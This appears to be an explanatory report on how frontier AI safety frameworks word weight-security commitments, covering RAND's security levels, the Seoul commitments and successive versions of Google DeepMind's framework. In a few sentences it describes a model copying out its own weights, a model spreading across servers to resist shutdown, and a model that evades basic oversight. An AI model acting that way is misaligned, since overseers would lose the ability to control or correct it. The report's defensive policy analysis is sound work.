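# Mandatory and recommended security measures in frontier AI safety frameworks

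## Model weights, safety frameworks and what makes a measure mandatory

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy published by a developer of highly capable AI models. It describes which model abilities the developer would consider dangerous, the tests it runs to find them, and the protections it will put in place once they appear. Securing the model's weights against theft is one of the most common protections, but developers differ considerably in how firmly they word it. OpenAI lists security practices it will require of itself, Google DeepMind recommends security levels, and other companies give examples or state a goal without a date. Outsiders therefore have to judge what a company has committed to from the wording of individual clauses.

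### What weights are, and what a thief gains

A model's weights are the numerical settings that training produces. The developer starts with a network whose settings are close to random, runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it, and adjusts the settings after each batch to improve the output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American policy research institute RAND, describes weights as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". They are stored as a very large file. The software that runs the model is ordinary by comparison, so anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

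To stop customers from using a model to plan, for example, a biological attack, a developer trains the model to refuse such requests, runs separate programs that monitor traffic and flag suspicious conversations, and bans accounts. Monitoring and bans work on the developer's own servers, so they don't affect a thief who runs the weights elsewhere. A stolen model is still trained to refuse, but whoever holds the weights can resume the training and reward the model for complying.

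Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, states that release or alteration of the weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report states that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps secure possession of the weights. According to RAND, a thief who obtains the weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" them.

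The theft of model weights also cannot be undone. When a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, the developer can patch the version on its servers for every customer, but it cannot patch a stolen copy. Because the original stays in place, the developer may not notice the theft for a long time, and the thief can easily make more copies. Even if the police catch the thief, nobody can show that the last copy is gone. The damage shrinks somewhat as better models appear, but a stolen model that can help with a weapon keeps that ability. The protection therefore has to be in place before the model becomes worth stealing, which is a good reason to tie security to what a model can do rather than wait for an incident.

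### Copying, tampering and self-exfiltration

Most writing on weight security is about exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems. The attacker may be an employee or an outsider, and outsiders range from opportunists to states running top-priority operations. RAND grades defences on a five-level scale by the strongest attacker each should withstand.

Unauthorised modification differs from theft in that the attacker changes the weights in place, for instance to weaken the model's refusals or plant a hidden behaviour, and the developer goes on serving the altered model to its customers. A cap on outgoing traffic helps prevent copying but does not prevent modification. One of Google's examples of extra security measures is a review of training data for signs of tampering. Unlike theft, modification can be reversed if the developer notices it and restores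 a clean copy.

A model may also copy out its own weights. Google mentions this in one sentence, in the part of its framework on misalignment and on models that speed up AI research. It uses RAND's scale for that part too, though it concedes that RAND did not design the scale specifically for this case. Much of the defence against theft works by keeping attackers out, but a model running on the developer's machines is already inside, often with permissions it needs for its tasks. METR warned in the first edition of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), that a model able to spread across servers and earn money for its own upkeep could be hard to shut down once it had access to its weights.

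### The parts of a safety framework

METR traces the idea of safety frameworks to its own work in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to try it, with its Responsible Scaling Policy in September that year. Six companies then published safety policies for Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. In a companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the government collected promising practices and warned readers not to take them for "government policy that must be enacted". Detailed frameworks were still rare in August 2024, when METR counted three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

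A full framework has five parts, and Google's can serve as the example.

- The threshold describes an ability that triggers further protection. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google sets it at a model that helps people of low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".
- The evaluation finds out how near a model is to the threshold. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets alert thresholds, so that it has notice before a model gets there.
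- The protections fall into security for the weights and safeguards on deployment.
- The decision-maker judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google identifies this body only as "the appropriate governance function".
- The revision rule provides for change. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and expects it "to evolve substantially".

METR compared twelve frontier AI safety frameworks in December 2025. All twelve included deployment safeguards, some arrangement for accountability and a rule for updating the policy. Eleven included security for model weights (the exception was the Korean company Naver), nine included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development. These counts show whether a framework includes a measure, not whether the measure is mandatory, so Google's recommended security levels and OpenAI's required controls count equally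 as weight security.

### The Seoul commitments

The frameworks became something like an industry norm on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government said that companies without a framework would each publish one by the next summit, in France.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text, mentions weights twice. The signatories affirm that they will "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect proprietary and unreleased weights. They also commit to explaining how they will keep risks within their thresholds, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". This second passage commits signatories to describing their controls, but each company decides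 for itself how strong "robust" controls must be and against whom. The word "unreleased" excludes weights that developers have published for anyone to download, since these no longer need protection from theft.

The sentence on stopping is much firmer. If mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The practical force of this commitment is hard to judge because each company sets its own thresholds (with input from governments "as appropriate") and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk exceeds them. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided the companies publish the changes and their reasons.

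The commitments include a promise to publish a safety framework by a set date, but they attach no penalty for missing it. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by December 2025. Six of the original sixteen do not appear on METR's list from that month of developers with a published framework: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. They may have missed the date, or METR may have applied a stricter test of what counts as a framework than those companies would.

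### Must, should and may

Technical standards have a long-standing convention for wording requirements. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines three main grades for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's protocols. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows an implementer to depart from an item for valid reasons, but only after understanding and carefully weighing the full implications. MAY marks an item as "truly optional". *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) later clarified that the words carry these meanings only in capitals, which suggests that readers easily confuse the defined meanings with the ordinary ones.

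The international standards bodies ISO and IEC draw much the same distinction with "shall", "should" and "may". The 2018 edition of their drafting rules defines a requirement as a set of "objectively verifiable criteria" that a user must meet in full to claim conformance, and a recommendation as a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable, without excluding others. Drafters may not use "sufficiently strong" in a requirement because the phrase is subjective, a rule that many sentences about AI security would break. ISO/IEC (2021) kept the rule in the next edition.

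Company frameworks also depart from the convention by using "will" in most of their sentences. IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, the style guidance of an engineers' association, reserves "will" for statements of fact and bars it from mandatory requirements. Using "will" is not necessarily evasive, because a standards body addresses other firms, whereas a company is describing its own future conduct, and "will" is the natural English for that. But readers can take "we will implement strong controls" as either a promise or a forecast. The wording does not create a legal duty in either case. ISO and IEC note that a standard does not bind anyone by itself, though legislation or a contract can make it binding. The same is true of company frameworks, and some laws now attach duties to them.

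Most clauses on weight security can be sorted into four levels by how strongly they are worded. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reprints passages from the other companies' frameworks, as they stood in December 2025, and these passages illustrate the four levels alongside Google's.

- A required measure is one that the developer states it will take, with a stated consequence if it does not. OpenAI comes close for models at its High capability threshold: it lists security practices that it "will require", and it does not deploy such models until it has sufficiently minimised the risks.
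- A recommended measure is one that the developer calls appropriate while leaving itself free to proceed without it. Google's security levels are of this kind, and Google addresses them to "the field of frontier AI" at large.
- An illustrative measure shows what a protection might consist of. Google introduces a list of insider checks and monitoring practices with "may include, for example". Microsoft has a hybrid, "Examples of requirements", which leaves the reader to guess whether each item on the list is compulsory.
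- A public goal is an aim that the developer announces without undertaking to reach it by any particular time. The coding company Magic writes of controls that will make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors, "and eventually state-level actors". Everything after "eventually" is a goal, in a sentence that opens as a promise.

A company's recommendation can be weaker than Bradner's SHOULD, which requires an engineer to weigh the consequences before departing from it. A company has to weigh the consequences of departing from its own recommendation only if its framework requires it.

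### Five questions to put to a clause

The verb alone settles little, as the Seoul text already suggests. These questions bring out the rest.

1. What verb does the developer use, and who is its subject? "We will implement" is about the writer. "The field should apply" is about everybody, and commits no one in particular.
2. What triggers the measure? Amazon's security measures begin "upon determining" that a model has reached a threshold, so a late evaluation means late protection. OpenAI's rule for its Critical threshold starts sooner, since it extends to models that the company forecasts will reach it.
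3. How specific is the content? Exact tools are not the only way to be specific. ISO and IEC in fact prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design: a table should withstand a stated load, and the drafters need not insist on four wooden legs. By analogy a developer can name the attacker that its security must stop and leave the tools open, which suits a field where the tools change quickly. The price is that performance may be slow and costly to test.
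4. What happens if the developer does not meet it? It may have to hold back deployment, halt training or publish an explanation, or nothing may follow. Meta, for one, wrote that it would "stop development" of a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk.
5. Who may waive or change it? A clause that an executive can set aside in private is weaker than the same clause with a named board and published reasons.

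Two invented clauses show how the answers can differ. Clause A reads, "We will protect the weights of highly capable models with security appropriate to the risk." Clause B reads, "Once a model passes our biological threshold, two employees should approve every export of its weights, and the servers that hold them should send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day."

| Question | Clause A | Clause B |
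|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Will", with the company as subject | "Should" |
| Trigger | "Highly capable", with no definition | A named threshold |
| Content | "Appropriate to the risk", with no test | Two approvals and a daily limit, both open to checking |
| If unmet | No stated consequence | No stated consequence |
| Waiver or change | No rule; the company decides what is appropriate | No rule; "should" leaves room to depart |

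Clause A is worded more firmly because it is a promise, but it is very hard to break. The company that made it decides what "appropriate" means, and almost any security could qualify. Clause B only recommends a limit of 10 gigabytes a day on outbound data, but an outsider can learn far more from it. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take a hundred days to copy out, which gives a security team time to notice. An auditor who found a higher limit would also know that the company had departed from its own advice. However, a patient thief might still succeed within the limit, and the specific number could become outdated.

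Neither clause describes a mandatory measure. Clause B would if it said "will" instead of "should" and added that the company will not deploy the model while either control is missing. If the company also named the officer who may grant exceptions and committed to publishing each exception, outsiders could see when the rule was waived. The same changes would do little to strengthen clause A, because nobody could establish that the security had fallen short.

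## The five RAND security levels and the attackers they assume

Google's framework takes its security scale from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which pairs each of five security levels with a class of attacker. RAND wrote the report partly with safety frameworks in mind. Several developers had already committed to security in proportion to a model's risk, but their documents did not yet contain concrete plans for doing so, so outsiders had no common reference for comparing companies.

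The scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excludes tampering, sabotage and misuse through ordinary customer access, so a developer could reach a high level and still have weak defences against someone who wants to alter the model.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into classes by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. The table condenses both sets of definitions as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Its figures are rough upper limits for each class.

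| Class of attacker | Staff and time | Budget | Starting position | Goal of the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1: likely to thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely to thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
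| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with fewer resources and significant access | SL3: likely to thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | SL4: likely to thwart most standard operations of this kind |
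| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most operations of this kind |

The classes describe individual operations, so the same organisation can run operations in more than one class. A leading intelligence agency may run a hundred OC4 operations in a year and reserve OC5 resources for a handful of targets. A company that claims to be secure "against states" could therefore mean either class, although the attacker's budget is a hundred times larger in OC5 than in OC4.

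OC3 puts outside hackers and the company's own employees in one class, although they attack in different ways. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same. The SL3 measures combine what is necessary for both, so a company that could stop a criminal gang but not a disgruntled researcher would not meet SL3.

RAND hedges the goal of each level. It describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to stop their assumed attackers, and says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so. Three of the five goals cover only "most" operations in their class.

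### How RAND built the scale

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, according to the methods chapter (the conclusion gives 31). Six were national security officials and fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The rest came from the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats.

The team used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking methods, which are running unauthorised code, abusing credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, supplier compromises, eavesdropping and similar indirect routes to data, physical intrusion, and human intelligence work such as bribery and extortion. Most of the attack vectors have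 a documented real-world precedent. For the rest, RAND relied on experts who judged a new technique likely to work or vouched for cases that are not public.

The experts then helped rate how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of the chance that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An attack counts as successful if it makes real progress towards stealing the weights, even if it does not complete the theft.

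RAND warns that a low score can still mean a substantial risk over time, because each score covers a single operation. RAND doesn't include a calculation, but if each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

RAND used the scores to help decide the level at which each defence belongs. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. If a form of physical attack scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered them. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly to allow for how measures interact and for the need for several layers of defence.

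All of this is structured expert judgement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the scores as a conceptual centre of mass rather than a mathematical average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, where the evidence is mostly secret. RAND did not build a system to any of its lists and attack it, so which attackers the measures would stop remains an estimate.

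RAND thinks the estimates may well be too low. Officials said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also objects to the common practice of estimating an attack's cost from the market price of its tools. A state that already has a stock of unreported software flaws can reuse one at very little cost, so a target that looks expensive to attack may be cheap for the attackers of greatest concern.

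### The step up at each level

For every level RAND lists concrete measures, which it calls the level's benchmark. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it.

SL1 amounts to the protection that comes with modern commercial software and cloud services. SL2 extends good industry practice across the whole company, which keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks every copy, manages encryption keys with a dedicated system, and has outsiders review its defences. Experts largely agreed on the measures for both levels. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ adds measures against them.

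SL3 mainly changes how employees access the weights. Fewer people have access, and they work through a software interface designed to make copying difficult. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person, and the company runs an insider threat programme. It also pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, including attacks that start with an employee's permissions. Two independent layers of security must stand between an attacker and the weights, on the assumption that one will fail.

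Experts disagreed sharply about how few people should have access. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that a well-designed interface eases the conflict because it lets researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

SL3 seems achievable for an ordinary company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the research know-how behind a model, and concluded that security-conscious defence contractors already maintain level 3 protection for insights. Their level 3 adds measures to RAND's level 3 for weights, so the weight measures alone should be achievable too.

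At SL4, the company no longer trusts software at the most critical points. Hardware has to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and the company isolates where the weights are stored. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. The company bans unauthorised devices, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

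Experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. In mid-2024 RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. The experts disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful with almost no side effects and others considered ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work.

SL5 requires a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent security layers, and protection equivalent to what the US government gives its top-secret compartmented information. If a critical system fails, staff may not plug in an outside device to fix it, even if customers lose service. In 2024, RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible". Some of the work, such as redesigning data centres, may take years, and full SL5 will probably require help from the national security community.

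Under the SL5 benchmark, weights stay on an isolated network "except for production use", because a model that answers customers online cannot be completely cut off. This exception matters for any company that sells access to its models. RAND called for more research on specialised hardware to close the gap.

Experts disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some believed that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, the upper benchmarks waste a great deal of effort, and if the second is right, SL5 cannot achieve its goal. RAND's lists are a compromise between these views, which is a good reason to treat the boundary between SL4 and SL5 as much less certain than that between SL1 and SL2.

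### A level's goal and its benchmark

Each level therefore combines a goal, which identifies the attacker a system should withstand, with a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures that experts think the system would need to do so. In ISO and IEC terms, the goal is a performance requirement and the benchmark is a set of design requirements.

RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and intends them to inform security teams' judgment, not replace it. A company can adopt every listed measure and still miss the goal, for instance if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere in its systems. RAND also accepts that a company may achieve a similar result in a slightly different way. This is hard to reconcile with its description of the lists as minimum requirements, and it leaves unclear how far a company can depart from a benchmark and still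 claim to meet that security level.

Suppose two companies both announce SL3 protection for their weights. Company A has implemented every measure in the benchmark, but its latest security test showed that a researcher could copy the weights, and fixing this will take months. Company B has skipped several measures, including decoys for intruders and the government security standard that RAND lists. But it lets only twenty people access the weights, and a well-funded outside team with an employee's login tried for six months to steal them and failed.

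Company A can claim SL3 based on the benchmark, and Company B based on the goal. An auditor using a checklist would pass only Company A, while an auditor concerned about disgruntled employees would probably pass only Company B.

If a framework cites an SL without saying whether it means implementing the benchmark or withstanding the attackers, the developer is free to choose later. Outsiders could check a promise to implement the SL3 benchmark item by item, but the list will become outdated, and RAND expected its AI-specific recommendations to change rapidly. A promise to withstand OC3 attackers would still apply as techniques change, but checking it would require simulating an attack by ten professionals with months of time and up to $1 million, as well as one by a senior employee.

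The developer also needs to say where the level applies, because strong security in the training cluster does little good if the same weights are less well protected elsewhere. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises.

Since 2026, it has also been unclear which assets a security level covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the original levels weight security levels, or WSLs, to distinguish them from their new levels for algorithmic insights. They note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. If that company is described simply as "SL4", the label could apply only to its weights.

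### Specifying and pricing the upper levels

The most detailed later work concerns SL5. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, later reported more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators.

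*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, turns part of RAND's outline into specific controls. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations use. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff programmes because these take longest to prepare. Companies that start now should be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

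The design uses a network with no external connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where systems can work directly with the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

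This design could severely hamper developers that spread training across several sites, since their machines normally exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under the rule. They speculate that sites could instead exchange their updates once a day on physical media.

Chips are another obstacle, because the draft calls for AI processors that protect a model even when an attacker controls the host computer or has physical possession of the hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors do not fully do this, because their memory isolation depends on a protected area in a separate central processor and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so an AI company has to ask its suppliers for them well in advance.

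The draft sets five grades of vetting and monitoring for staff. Only people in the highest grade may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two must be present. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest a private organization can feasibly come to a government clearance, but leave open whether it is enough. They also do not know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state.

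The draft is broader than RAND's scale because it also aims to prevent tampering and disruption. It does not yet include measures specific to a model that tries to copy itself out, and it is not binding. Its acknowledgements list security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, but note that being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the text. Even a company that adopted the standard in full would have its own chief security officer or site security manager certify its facilities, unless it invited an outside party to do so.

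The timetable may also be too slow for the draft's purpose. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might build its successors within one or two years. If those forecasts are right, SL5 could become available only after the models it is meant to protect.

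Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The figure covers entire data centres, and Nevo does not separate the extra cost of security from the cost of computing. He proposes starting with small government-backed pilots that would run finished models but not train large new ones. The government would own the full-scale facilities, which would operate as public-private partnerships.

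Nevo presents the programme as a way for the government and companies to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, so that preparation need not slow AI development. This partly answers the complaint about lost productivity, but if the tools were put to use, the isolated networks and supervised access would still slow daily work.

Levels 4 and 5 also impose burdens that are harder to measure in money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with twenty experts in 2025 and later sought comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They concluded that insight protection at these levels could reshape how a company operates by restricting travel, remote work and communication. Specialists from conventional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, but those with an intelligence background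 mostly considered them essential against states. Building and accrediting level 5 facilities can take years, as can assembling enough cleared staff, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to start on the slowest items before they are sure they need them.

Government guidance has lagged behind these drafts. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urges defence and intelligence agencies to establish consensus guidelines for protecting weights and to test them in a government facility. All the main proposals for SL5 rely on the state for vetting, facilities or intelligence about attackers, so a company that promised SL5 probably could not deliver it alone.

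### What level developers have reached

Outside estimates of developers' current security are mostly qualitative. In 2024, many of the experts RAND interviewed believed that organisations had already adopted many of the listed measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already be taking the lower-level measures to protect algorithmic insights. Although these are impressions rather than audits, they make it reasonable to guess that the leading companies' basic practices are at around SL1 and SL2.

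There is firmer agreement that developers fall short at the highest level. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged that frontier laboratories were far from having the security they would need against prioritised attacks by hostile states, which is roughly the OC5 threat. Nevo wrote that the United States was years from being able to keep such states out of AI systems, even if its security depended on it tomorrow, and that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them at that level.

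Neither judgement gives a particular company's security level, and neither provides much information about SL3 and SL4. A developer that claimed SL3 today could be well ahead of its rivals or merely describing the measures it had chosen to count. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know which measures were in place, which copies of the weights they covered, and how hard anyone had tried to get past them.

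## Google DeepMind: recommended security levels

Google recommends a security level for the weights of any model that reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), but leaves itself free to continue without it. The recommendations are in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google published on 17 April 2026. That is the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's undated web page *Frontier Safety*.

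| Critical Capability Level | What the model does, in brief | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps people of low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Security Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Security Level 2+ |
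| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | Security Level 2+ |
| Machine-learning research: acceleration level 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Security level 3 |
| Machine-learning research: automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Security level 4 |

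Google does not recommend level 5 for anything. It sets each level by weighing the damage a theft could do against how much the security would hinder innovation. It presents the levels as a minimum for the whole industry and says its own security may often exceed them. It also says the levels will be of limited use unless the entire field adopts them.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons. The other, for stealth and situational awareness, covers a model that understands its own deployment and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it will undermine human control. Google does not recommend a security level for either TCL.

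### Security Level 2+

Security Level 2+ is Google's own addition to the RAND scale. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. Google gives these examples:

- dedicated insider risk teams
- background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- a review of training data for signs of tampering
- compulsory use of sandboxes, or isolated environments, for processing untrusted inputs
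- simulated attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries, including the skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for months
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

Insiders and crime syndicates make up RAND's class OC3, so level 2+ targets much the same attackers as SL3. Google says only that the 2+ measures are designed to address the risk from these attackers, which is weaker than saying the measures would probably stop them.

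In a footnote on level 3, Google mentions additional steps to prevent "unilateral access", harden infrastructure and prevent data from leaving. This suggests that at level 2+, one employee acting alone might still be able to copy the weights, and that the company would rely on its insider risk team to notice.

But Google does not commit to the measures at any level. It explains in another footnote that its levels are "generally aligned" with RAND's in goals and principles, not benchmarks. This is sensible because tools in the field change quickly, but it makes the boundary between levels 2+ and 3 hard to locate. The two levels have overlapping goals, and the measures that would separate them are only examples. An auditor could easily disagree with Google about which level a system had reached.

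Google also wants its security to prevent unauthorised modification of the weights, which RAND's scale does not cover. Only one of the examples for 2+, the review of training data, explicitly addresses tampering.

### The risk acceptance rule

Section 1.3.5 of the framework sets out when Google will consider a model's risk acceptable for further development or deployment. The following rule applies to the misuse risks, which are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

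1. Google assesses what the model could do without protections. If the model reaches none of the capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable and the rule asks nothing more.
2. If the model has reached a level, Google assesses whether safeguards on deployment have brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. This condition applies only to releases outside the company.
3. Google also assesses the security of the weights. This condition has no exception for models that stay inside the company, which makes sense because a thief can steal a model that has never been released.

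Google satisfies the security condition if the weights have the recommended level of security, if it "otherwise assess[es]" that the security already applied is adequate, or if it assesses that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

The word "or" makes the recommended level optional. Google can miss the level without breaking the rule by relying on the adequacy clause or the case for open release, both of which depend on its own judgment. To make the level mandatory, Google would have to delete both alternatives or let someone else decide whether they apply.

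Suppose a Google model reaches the acceleration threshold, for which Google recommends level 3, but Google protects it at level 2+. Two rivals protect similarly capable models at SL2. Google could conclude that its security is adequate because it exceeds theirs. It would then have complied with the framework without reaching level 3, and the framework would not require it to reach level 3 later or to announce that it had used the adequacy clause. If the rivals improved to level 3, the comparison would no longer support Google's conclusion, but Google could look for other grounds, since it offers the comparison only as an example of how security might be adequate.

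Google makes a reasonable argument for some flexibility when it explains why it might adjust a recommended level. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, stealing Google's version adds little risk, and expensive security would achieve little. Google refers here to "publicly available models" with weaker security.

The adequacy clause is broader than the argument. It refers to "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles" and does not require that those models be publicly available. If a competitor's model is poorly secured but has not been stolen, its existence does not make Google's weights less worth stealing. The clause also does not limit the comparison to other companies' models. Read literally, it would let Google compare a new model with one of its own and judge the new model's security adequate because it is the same as the old one's.

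A developer cannot publish its weights and also protect them from theft, so a framework that allows open release needs an exception for it. Google states its test for this exception in general terms and does not specify what evidence would show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The rule for the two research thresholds has the same three alternatives. Google recommends no security level for Tracked Capability Levels. The CBRN capability level falls under the misuse rule, which refers to a recommended level "stated below", but Google states none for it. The rule for stealth and situational awareness includes only adequacy and open release. A model at either level therefore has to meet whatever security Google considers adequate.

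Google's rule also says that it will accept a risk "if" certain conditions are met, not "only if" they are. Google does not state in this section that it will halt a model that fails them. The part on deployment is firmer, saying that external deployments take place "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". That requirement restricts release, but it does not stop Google from continuing to train or store a model whose weights are poorly protected.

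### "Required" in one section, "recommended" in another

In section 1.3.3 of the framework, Google describes the document's mitigations as those that "will be required to bring a model to an acceptable level of risk". Read alone, this sentence could suggest that level 2+ is mandatory rather than recommended for a model at the CBRN threshold.

The most natural way to reconcile the passages is to read "required" as meaning necessary to make a model safe enough, not as a promise by Google to take those measures. Even so, the sentence doesn't fit the acceptance rule, under which a model can have an acceptable level of risk without the recommended security. The next sentence in section 1.3.3 weakens it further, since Google may decide on the specific mitigations only when a model reaches a threshold. Section 1.3.5 is the better guide to what Google has committed to, because it deals with security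 levels directly and in detail.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

Google has mostly kept or raised the security levels since first assigning them, but it has weakened its wording about what happens if protections are not ready.

| Version | CBRN and cyber | Accelerating AI research | Automating AI research | If protections are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | None assigned | None assigned | None assigned | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols |
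| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | The response plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | No mention of a hold; first acceptance rule |
| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Level 2+ | Level 3 | Level 4 | No mention of a hold; revised acceptance rule |

Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its framework four days before the Seoul summit. The framework used its own security scale, from 0, the industry's normal practice, to 4, where staff generally could not access the weights. Google estimated that its levels 1 to 4 corresponded roughly to RAND levels 3 to 5. It did not specify a level for any threshold, leaving that to future work.

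The clause on delayed protections was stronger than anything in later versions. If a model passed the early warning tests before its protections were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. The stated purpose was to ensure that models would not reach a CCL "without appropriate security mitigations". The clause let Google choose something other than a pause and did not define "appropriate", but it named an outcome that Google intended to prevent.

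Zach Stein-Perlman, an early critic, argued that version 1.0 contained no commitments. He pointed out that Google often wrote "aim" but never "commit". Even the testing schedule was an aim, with evaluations planned for every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. He thought the document was too vague to commit to, because no safety measure followed from any test result.

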